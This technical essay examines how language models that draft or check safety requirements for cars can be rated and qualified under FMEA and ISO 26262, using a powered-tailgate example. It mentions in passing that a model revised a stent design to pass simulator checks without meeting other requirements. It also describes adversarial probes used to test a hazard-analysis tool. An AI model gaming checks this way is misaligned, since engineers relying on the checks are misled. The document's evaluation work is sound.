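The scores rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. On the reference card, an occurrence score of 5 means 2 failures per thousand, and a score of 10 means 100 or more. Moving from 5 to 10 doubles the RPN, although the failure rate rises at least fiftyfold.

Renumbering the ranks can even reverse the order of two failures. Suppose that another wrong requirement makes the tailgate rattle, with S = 3, O = 4 and D = 5. Its RPN is 60, so it comes before the crushing force of 1,500 N, whose RPN is 48. If the top three severities had the numbers 12, 13 and 14 instead of 8, 9 and 10, the severities would stay in the same order, but the crushing force would have an RPN of 72 and come first.

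Critics have long made this point. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". An expert group on particle therapy, a form of radiation treatment, still uses RPNs in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) but acknowledges the same problem. The group adds that a higher RPN doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when severity is high and occurrence low, or the reverse. An RPN of 192 therefore doesn't mean four times the danger of an RPN of 48.

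*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) raises a more basic objection: "Is the risk of a hazard less severe just because we can detect it?" Detection before release lowers the risk by making harm less likely, but the harm would be just as severe if it occurred, and multiplying the scores into one number makes this easy to forget. The paper also criticises the ISO 26262 hazard ratings as ambiguous, especially those for exposure. Adding those ratings is easier to justify than multiplying FMEA scores, because the paper describes the ISO scales as logarithmic. If each step represents roughly the same factor, adding the ranks amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities.

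The car industry has largely replaced the formula with a table. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), Action Priority replaces the RPN in the joint AIAG and VDA handbook. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced the method. The table assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. At high priority, the team must improve prevention or detection, or document why the existing measures are enough. At medium priority, it should do one of these, and at low priority, the company decides whether to act.

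*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compared action priority with the risk priority number (RPN) on 10,000 random combinations of scores. Of the 3,199 combinations with high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, a common threshold for action. For example, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 2 has a high priority but an RPN of only 80, so the threshold could exclude a lethal failure because its detection score is good. Real failures don't have random scores, so the share in a real project could be quite different.

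The tailgate outputs get these priorities in the version of the table that Barsalou prints:

| Output | Priority if S = 8 | Priority if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,500 N | Low | Low |
| 150 N, with an irrelevant standard | Medium | Medium |
| Stop at 150 N | Medium | High |

With a severity of 10, the table requires the team to act on the misaligned rule or justify leaving it alone. This is sensible, but it depends on the low occurrence score. If occurrence rises to 6, all three outputs have high priority, and the table no longer helps the team choose between them. If it falls to 1, all three have low priority, even with the worst scores for severity and detection. An engineer who believes that the model practically never misreads a purpose can therefore give the misaligned rule low priority despite its severity. For most drafting tasks, nobody has measured how often such misreadings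 occur.

### How much evidence a tool needs

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 part 8 has separate rules for the software that engineers use to develop a car. These rules lead to a tool confidence level (TCL). *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, bases the first rating, tool impact (TI), on whether a tool failure can put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected. The rating is TI1 if neither can happen and TI2 otherwise.

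The second rating, tool error detection (TD), expresses how confident the company is that its process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings combine as follows:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Qualification is the formal process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need it, and the effort depends on both the TCL and the ASIL of the product. Tools at TCL1 do not need it, but this does not mean that they are of higher quality. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* explains that engineers may not rely on a TCL1 tool and have to check everything it produces.

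A model that drafts requirements has impact TI2 because it can introduce a fault. A requirements checker also has impact TI2, even if it never changes a word without approval, because it can miss a dangerous requirement. The LRF's example leaves out missed faults, but the question about undetected faults covers them.

The TD rating of such tools is harder to decide. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) classify a tool that the chip company NVIDIA uses to check software requirements for its vehicle platform. They rate it TI2 and TD1, so they expect TCL1. They list missed problems among its risks and rely on safeguards in the tool, rules for its use and later development work to catch them. They allow its findings to support the case that the requirements are adequate, but never as the only evidence.

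Their argument for automation makes it hard to accept TD1 for every kind of error. They point out that thousands of artifacts produce tens of millions of pairs to compare (7,000 artifacts make about 24.5 million), which would take people tens of thousands of working days. If engineers don't have time to compare these pairs, they won't recheck them for contradictions that the checker missed. Later tests may reveal some of the wrong numbers, but tests derived from a misaligned requirement will rarely reveal that it is misaligned.

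Validas is stricter about tools that decide whether an AI model is good enough to release. It says they typically need TCL3 because their errors can hide real defects. The company sells tool qualification, so it benefits from this view, but the same reasoning applies to a requirements checker if engineers treat the requirements it doesn't flag as approved.

Engineers can rate TD more accurately by listing the possible errors separately. Wildmoser and colleagues recommend dividing an error when its description is too vague to assign a check to it. For a file compression program, they divide "file corrupted" into corrupted content and corrupted properties, because different checks find them. "Wrong requirement" is also too vague. An engineer can divide it into a contradiction of the source, a misleading reference and a missed purpose, and might rate these TD1, TD2 and TD3 respectively.

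In *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the whole tool the confidence level of its worst error. The drafting model in this example would therefore be rated TCL3, even if reviewers reliably catch its wrong numbers. This is a strong reason to record misaligned outputs separately, because a single entry for all errors would probably get the rating of the most familiar ones.

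The list could still omit misaligned outputs, because Wildmoser and colleagues define a tool failure as a wrong output for a valid input, and call an output wrong if parts of it don't map correctly to the input. "Stop at 150 N" maps correctly to a specification that contains only a force limit, so by this definition the model hasn't failed, just as the tailgate hasn't malfunctioned when it stops as specified. An engineer who wants the list to cover the child has to treat the need to protect the child as part of the input, even if it isn't in the prompt.

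### Qualifying a model that changes

Suppose a company rates its drafting model TCL3 and wants to qualify it. ISO 26262 offers four methods: relying on experience from earlier use, evaluating the supplier's development process for the tool, validating the tool by testing it, and using a tool developed to a safety standard. Each method depends on the tool staying the same long enough for the evidence to apply.

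Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, lists details that engineers have to record about a tool before they evaluate it, including its version, configuration, operating environment, uses, known faults and the highest ASIL for which it is suitable. A company that uses a language model over the internet may not control the version, and the provider may replace it within months. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* says that a certificate cannot cover all future versions of a tool. When the version changes, the company must at least reassess the reasoning behind the qualification.

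A company can avoid surprise updates by downloading an open-weight model, running it on its own computers, and freezing the model and its settings. It then gives up the improvements in newer models, and the quality of the output can still vary with the wording of the prompt and from run to run.

Experience from earlier use is weak evidence for a new version. It is also biased, because a misaligned requirement that nobody questioned looks like a success. The methods based on the development process would require an AI company to open its training process to assessors, and one of them would also require the company to have followed a safety standard from the start. Siemens, which sells tools that it qualifies by validation, prefers validation because auditing a process doesn't guarantee that anyone followed it.

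A company can validate a model whose output varies by estimating its error rate instead of recording a single pass. If a checker misses 1% of defects, independently of one another, the probability that it finds all of *n* planted defects is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A company whose checker finds all 299 can therefore be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such defects. A checker that misses half of them would usually fail within the first few. The result applies only to defects like the planted ones, and the company has to repeat the test when the model changes. Running 13 defects 23 times each also gives 299 trials, but the evidence is much weaker because a model tends to miss the same defects every time.

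Most companies will therefore find it easier to aim for TCL1 by adding checks around the model. Slotosch and colleagues describe this approach for 37 conventional tools at an automotive supplier. Eleven initially needed qualification, but only one still did after the team added mostly simple checks, such as inspecting log files. They also suggest using a second, independently developed tool, but warn that two tools can share a component and fail together. Two language models given the same incomplete specification have a similar problem.

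Other industries have their own versions of these rules. DO-330, which accompanies the aviation software standard DO-178C, sets five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sorts offline tools into T1, T2 and T3. T2 covers tools that can fail to reveal a defect, and T3 covers tools whose output can end up in the running software. A requirements checker therefore resembles a T2 tool and a drafting model a T3 tool, although these classes predate language models. Slotosch and colleagues, writing when ISO 26262 was new, note that both schemes keep a tool's class the same even if a later step would catch its errors. In aviation, though, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output.

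*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that this is less of a problem because safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified internal workings, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. This is broadly the reasoning behind TCL1, and it works well when the error is a wrong number. But the paper also says that engineers often reconstruct the design rationale for a certification review instead of recording it when they make the decision. A qualified person can't verify a requirement against a reason that nobody has written down yet. The paper therefore proposes that a named person take responsibility for every statement from the start, which would make TD1 more credible for misaligned outputs.

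### Does misalignment make an output more severe?

One position is that the impact level should account for misalignment. The wording of Otten and colleagues supports this, since they intend their scale to cover misaligned outputs too, and they include direct influence on the design under high impact. A misread purpose can also spread through many artifacts at once, which fits this position.

This position is reasonable when a company rates a use in advance. Nobody knows which kind of error the model will make before it drafts anything, so a cautious company should consider the worst one. If the task is to draft requirements for protecting people from a powered tailgate, the worst error is an internally consistent set of documents that specify a tailgate that traps people.

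Raising the severity of an individual output just because it is misaligned works badly, because it confuses how far an error spreads with how much harm it does. Suppose that a model misreads the purpose of a clip that holds the luggage cover. The team may have to change the drawings, the parts list and the manual, but nobody gets hurt. A force limit wrongly set at 1,500 N is an error in a single number, but that much force could crush a child's arm. If misalignment raised the severity on its own, the clip error might be rated above the wrong force limit. And since almost any requirement can miss its purpose, most drafting tasks would end up at the highest level, and engineers could no longer use the ratings to decide what to check first.

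The opposing position is that severity should rate only the harm, with misalignment recorded under detection and scope (the number of artifacts that depend on the error). FMEA and the tool rules both support this separation. Barsalou notes that better prevention or detection doesn't change the severity of a failure's effect, and that lowering severity usually takes a different design concept. A more attentive reviewer makes the tailgate less likely to reach customers, but doesn't reduce how badly it could injure a child. Designing the tailgate to reverse on contact does reduce the injury.

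This position is better, but it relies on someone having listed the failure, a weakness that FMEA shares with HAZOP. If the stated function is "stop at 150 N", a tailgate that stops on time but holds a child in place gets no row in the table and therefore no scores. Misalignment can thus make a hazard appear to have no severity by keeping it out of the table. To prevent this, the team has to ask how people could be harmed even when the function works as written.

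FMEA also has no column for how far an error has spread. The rule that stops the tailgate would get a detection score of 8 whether it appeared in one draft or in five finished documents, though correcting it would take far more work in the second case. Raising the severity score to account for this would repeat the mistake about the clip. A list of the artifacts that depend on the wrong output, kept next to the scores, is more useful because it shows the team what it would have to change.

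A third way to rate an output is to measure how far it departs from its source. A program can do this, but the result is a poor guide to harm. Limits of 1,500 N and 15 N both differ from 150 N by a factor of ten. A limit of 1,500 N could crush an arm, while one of 15 N would probably stop the tailgate before it had compressed its rubber seal, so it would never close properly. Changing "shall" to "may" in one place can remove a protection, while completely rewording a paragraph may do no harm. The misaligned rule doesn't depart from the vehicle specification at all, so it would get the best possible rating. Di Miscio and Saracino warn that the usual automatic scores for comparing texts, which count shared words or estimate similarity of meaning, don't accurately reflect details that matter for safety.

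For the tailgate rule, a team could record a severity of 10, because in the worst intended condition the tailgate traps a child. The team could give the rule a detection score of 8 while reviewers compare it only with the vehicle specification, and list the hazard table, the architecture, the tests and the manual as the artifacts that depend on it. A person should choose these scores, because language models rated hazards poorly in the tests by Wu and colleagues. If the team then adds a test with a dummy arm under the edge, the detection score might fall to 2. The severity would remain 10 until the tailgate reverses, and the four dependent artifacts would still need correcting.

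## Controls and what each one catches

The errors a control can catch depend on what it compares the output with: documents, physics, rules, a recorded need or the intent itself. For example, a test with a dummy arm reveals the fault in the tailgate rule, but a comparison with the vehicle specification doesn't. Otten and colleagues recommend stronger controls for riskier uses but don't measure how many errors any control catches.

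### Documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages in standards, manuals or old design records and adds them to the model's prompt. Joseph combined this with self-verification. The system splits a draft answer into claims, writes a question about each claim, answers the question from the documents and gives the answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, the system searches for more documents and tries again. It flags any unverified claims to the user.

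The test covered three engineering tasks: documenting computer-aided design (CAD) models, checking compliance with standards and finding old design data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification without documents | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

Joseph reports a 28% improvement, but that is over the weakest method. The combination's consistency score was 17% higher than that of retrieval alone. Five mechanical engineers rated the factual accuracy of the combined system's answers at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for self-verification, but they didn't rate retrieval alone. Their high rating is also hard to reconcile with a precision below one half. The models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2, are several generations old, so the order of the three methods is more informative than their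 scores.

The documents can also be wrong. Outdated standards caused 8% of the combined system's errors. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability* warns that large collections can mix vetted documents with outdated or incomplete ones. It adds that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

An ordinary program can check some claims about documents. In Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, a model that reports a new passage in a specification must also state that the old version has no equivalent. A program then searches the old text for similar wording and warns the engineers if it finds any. Cheng and colleagues stress that such checks flag likely failures but do not eliminate errors.

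For the tailgate, checks against documents could catch the limit of 1,500 N and the irrelevant standard, but not "stop at 150 N".

### Physics

Simulation can expose errors that no document mentions. *PowerFix* (2026), which describes a system for designing power converters, cites a test by Nau, Krummenauer and Zimmermann on 269 power supply tasks. OpenAI's o3 failed 74.6% of them on its own. When it could retrieve documents and revise its design after each circuit simulation, it solved 90.7%. The published figures don't separate the effect of the documents from that of the simulator.

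A model that can revise a design freely may change it in ways that pass the simulator's checks but meet no other requirement, as GPT-6 Astra did with the stent. *PowerFix* restricts this freedom. A physics-based diagnosis determines which kinds of repair are allowed, the language model ranks them, and an ordinary program makes the edits. The system accepts a change only after testing it on a separate copy of the design.

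*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) reports on two parts that GPT-6 Astra designed from functional requirements. Both eventually met every requirement but still had faults. The design for an engine's cylinder head initially met 66.7% of its requirements. The final version met them all but failed a check for valid solid geometry, because some surfaces had invalid boundaries where internal passages crossed. The chassis for a six-legged robot had protective tubing that ran all the way down to the feet, which contained no electrical parts. The tubing is physically possible, so a reviewer has to know what it protects to see that part of it is useless.

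### Rules

A compiler checks only syntax. Formal checks can test whether a design could ever break a rule, but someone first has to state the rule correctly.

Form is easier than meaning for both programs and language models to check. *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures* (2025) tested a language model on mismatches between a new component and an existing vehicle system. The results were correct in nine out of ten cases when the data types differed, nine out of ten when the communication mechanisms differed, and only three out of ten when the meanings differed. A mismatch in meaning could arise if one part sends a speed in miles per hour and the other reads the same number as kilometres per hour.

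Tetteh and colleagues built the most elaborate set of rule checks for hazard analysis. Their tool carries out STPA, which looks for commands that could be dangerous. The language model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four slots for every command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model may fill a slot only with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. A brake controller with two commands, "apply" and "release", gets eight slots, so the model can't skip the case where the brake releases too late.

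However, a command that neither the engineer nor the model lists gets no slots. Also, in the tests with DeepSeek-V3, eight answers broke off early, and the tool recorded their slots as "not applicable". The log contains the reason, but an engineer who reads only the table might think the model had examined these cases and ruled them out.

Eight automatic validators then check the finished analysis for vague language, passive voice (which can hide who is responsible), overconfidence, unverified standards, missing confidence levels, missing limitations, leaks of sensitive data and incomplete links. If they find an error, an export gate stops the tool from producing a PDF or emailing the analysis. An engineer can override the gate by giving a written reason. The tool always saves the analysis in two other formats for engineers to repair, so somebody could still forward a failed analysis by hand.

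### What the safety score measures

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 adversarial probes, short requests designed to provoke a particular fault, such as an invented citation or a skipped type of unsafe control action. They ran each probe three times under five sets of instructions and scored the 300 answers as unsafe (0), partly safe (1) or fully safe (2). They report that the mean score rose from 1.03 to 1.85.

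Without added instructions, the mean score was 1.03. With 21 principles for safety analysis in the prompt, it was 1.85, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. The principles include not inventing standards and giving every safety constraint a measurable condition. With Anthropic's general constitution for Claude, a published list of principles for the model's behaviour, in the prompt instead, the mean was 1.05, almost the same as without instructions. Adding eight more principles about logging, version control and the export gate to the original 21 made no significant difference.

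Only the instructions differed between these versions, so the rise is evidence for the 21 principles, not for the slots, the validators or the gate. The probes also closely resemble the principles, as both cover completeness, invented facts, overconfidence, consistency, confidentiality and collaboration with the engineer. Tetteh and colleagues didn't use the probes when writing the principles, but the result still mostly shows that a model follows its prompt. The scoring guide reflects the researchers' view of what is safe, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently.

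Another result from Tetteh and colleagues did not replicate. They had the tool analyse itself as a system that could contribute to harm, and used a keyword search to count how many of the eight further principles appeared in the analysis. In an early run, the count seemed to rise with stronger instructions and to reach eight only with the full set. When they repeated the test with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the search instead found six principles with no instructions and three with the full set. The count also depended partly on how much text the model wrote. They reported these problems and now use the count only to distinguish AI tools from other systems.

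A word search can't show whether a constraint serves its purpose. "The tailgate controller shall stop the tailgate when the closing force reaches 150 N" names the responsible part, contains a measurable condition and uses the active voice. With a confidence level and the required links, it would probably pass every validator. "The tailgate controller shall free a trapped person in a timely manner" would fail because "timely" is on the list of vague words, although this constraint is much closer to what the carmaker wants.

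### Recorded needs

Traceability links each statement to the need or source that justifies it. It can reveal a requirement that no need justifies, such as the four-second limit for closing the tailgate. It can also show what to review when a need changes. The RADIANT system in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) links generated system models to their requirements and flags the parts that a changed requirement affects.

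These links don't yet carry manual corrections back to the requirements. If an engineer changes "stop" to "reverse" in the generated model but doesn't update the requirement, the next automatic update could restore "stop".

A link also doesn't show whether the linked need supports the statement. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose storing each safety statement with its source evidence, assumptions, checks and review status. A reviewer could then see that the only evidence behind "stop at 150 N" is a force limit. They haven't yet tested this framework.

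### People who know the purpose

Experts can compare an output with an intent that nobody has written down. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a workflow that asks for their judgement before the model lists any hazards:

1. An engineer gives a short description of the system and its surroundings. The model turns it into requirements for what the system should do, and the engineer corrects and approves them.
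2. The model proposes hazards from the approved description, using categories based on safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries and refines the list.
3. The tool proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level, the industrial counterpart of an ASIL.

The first step, drafting a description of the system, matters most for misaligned outputs. If the draft description of the tailgate mentions only a force limit, the engineer can add that a trapped person must be able to get free, and the model will then consider this purpose when it looks for hazards. If the model is asked to "list hazards" in one step, the engineer can't make that correction beforehand.

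The institute tried its method on a limited case from collaborative manufacturing, where people and robots share a workspace. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract about the same work, reports that the method identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less effort than traditional workshops. The result was less complete than an analysis by experts alone. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unknown how much effort was saved or how much completeness was lost. The missing hazards may be the rare and serious ones, so the saved effort may not justify the less complete analysis.

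In *Req2Road* (2026), a model turned requirements for vehicle functions into test scenarios, and the researchers checked every scenario by hand. They could use the tests for 32 of the 36 requirements without changes. Most of the problems were in poorly specified edge cases and in requirements that contained "or" without listing every option, so reviewers with little time could start there. These results don't include any faults the reviewers missed.

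Validation with users directly compares the product with the need. Engineers could watch parents, delivery drivers and people in wheelchairs use a prototype tailgate, with a dummy in place of a child. This might reveal a purpose that the experts had overlooked, but only in the situations the engineers test, and it comes late in the project.

### Which controls catch which failures

| Control | Incorrect | Misleading | Misaligned |
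|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and citation checks | Some (measured) | Some | Few |
| Calculation and simulation | Many (measured) | Few | Only in simulated conditions |
| Compilers and formal checks | Those that break a rule | Missing or unlisted sources | Only if a rule states the intent |
| Traceability | Few | Statements without support | Requirements that nobody needs |
| Expert review | Many | Many | Some |
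| Validation with users | Those that affect use | Few | Many, in the conditions tried |

The two cells marked "measured" rest on indirect evidence from old models. Joseph measured the quality of answers, and Nau and colleagues measured solved tasks, but neither measured the share of errors that a control caught. The other cells are inferred from how each control works, supported in places by single cases such as the robot's tubing. These include every cell in the column for misaligned outputs, even those for the two controls that look most useful for finding such outputs.

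### Writing intent so that it can be checked

Engineers can make misaligned outputs easier to catch by recording the intent before a model drafts anything. A useful record has five parts, shown here with invented entries for the tailgate.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The tailgate closes without injuring or trapping anyone |
| Conditions | Any closing movement, in hot or cold weather, with a full or weak battery and people of any size nearby |
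| Rationale | The force limit reduces injury on contact but doesn't free a trapped person |
| Assumption | The person who presses the button can see the tailgate (review this before adding control by phone) |
| Forbidden outcome | One second after contact, the tailgate still holds part of a person |

The forbidden outcome is the easiest part to test. *AutoReq* (2017), a method for writing and verifying requirements for control systems, separates what engineers assume from what must then hold. In its aircraft landing gear example, the engineer assumes the pilot's handle is down and asserts that the gear is not retracting. *AutoReq* also replaces a requirement that the gear "eventually" extend, because a control system needs a time limit.

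For the tailgate, the assumption would be that a person's arm is under the edge while the drive is closing. The assertion would be that, one second after contact, the gap is wide enough to pull the arm out. A simulation of "stop at 150 N" fails the assertion because the gap doesn't grow after the tailgate stops. The record has turned a misaligned requirement into an incorrect one, which a program can detect.

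Stating an outcome instead of a mechanism also rules out a tailgate that reverses by only five millimetres, because that tailgate would still hold the arm and fail this test. The designers remain free to use another solution, such as a drive that releases so that a child can push the tailgate up.

The record is most valuable when engineers turn it into tests, but those tests still cover only the conditions on the list. If nobody had thought of a weak battery, the tailgate might pass and then lose power halfway through its reversal. Whoever writes the record also has to know what the requirement is for. A model that drafts the record from the vehicle specification may give the purpose as "limit the closing force", and "stop at 150 N" would then pass again. Giving the record to a model that checks requirements isn't enough either. The models that Shefa and colleagues tested had a description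 of how the robotic arm would be used and still missed most correctness defects.

### The cost of checking

There is little data on whether models save more time than people spend checking their work. *Bridging the economic safety gap* (Beck, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) reports "initial efficiency gains" from a hazard analysis assistant at Fraunhofer IKS, but its abstract gives no numbers. The clearest figure is still the 80 hours that a tool saved in the study by Abbaspour and colleagues.

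The length of the output gives a rough idea of the review work. In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 183 unsafe control actions and 177 safety constraints per system, or 360 items to review. GPT-4o wrote about 81 items. At five minutes per item (an invented figure), an engineer would need 30 hours to review the longer analysis and almost seven for the shorter one. If the longer analysis had saved the same 80 hours of drafting, review would take up all the time saved at about 13 minutes per item. An engineer who has to imagine a driving situation and look up a source could easily need that long.

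Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. They also point to earlier research on the validation burden, which arises because models can produce more output while people's capacity to review it stays the same. A company that plans its staffing around the time saved on drafting may have too few people to review the drafts.

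Programs are easy to rerun, so it makes sense to have them check numbers, syntax, links and quotations first. Experts then have more time to check whether the output suits its purpose, which the programs can't do. But this order works only if the experts don't treat an output that has passed the automatic checks as already reviewed.

### Official guidance on models as engineering tools

Most official guidance on AI and safety deals with AI inside products. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, helps engineers assess a pedestrian detector that uses machine learning, but not a language model that drafts the detector's requirements.

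ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, comes closer because its scope includes using AI to design and develop safety-related functions. However, it is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements that a company could show it has met.

The general rules for software tools in ISO 26262 and DO-330 predate language models but also apply to them. As of December 2026, no standards body or regulator appears to have published binding requirements specifically for language models used as engineering tools. SafeTRANS lists confidence measures, qualification and certification for AI-based tools among the open questions.

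Companies have to make their own case for relying on a model and need records to support it. For every run, the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues saves the model's name, the settings, and digital fingerprints of the system description and the instructions. An assessor can later use the fingerprints to check whether the inputs changed, but the records don't guarantee that a repeated run will give the same analysis.
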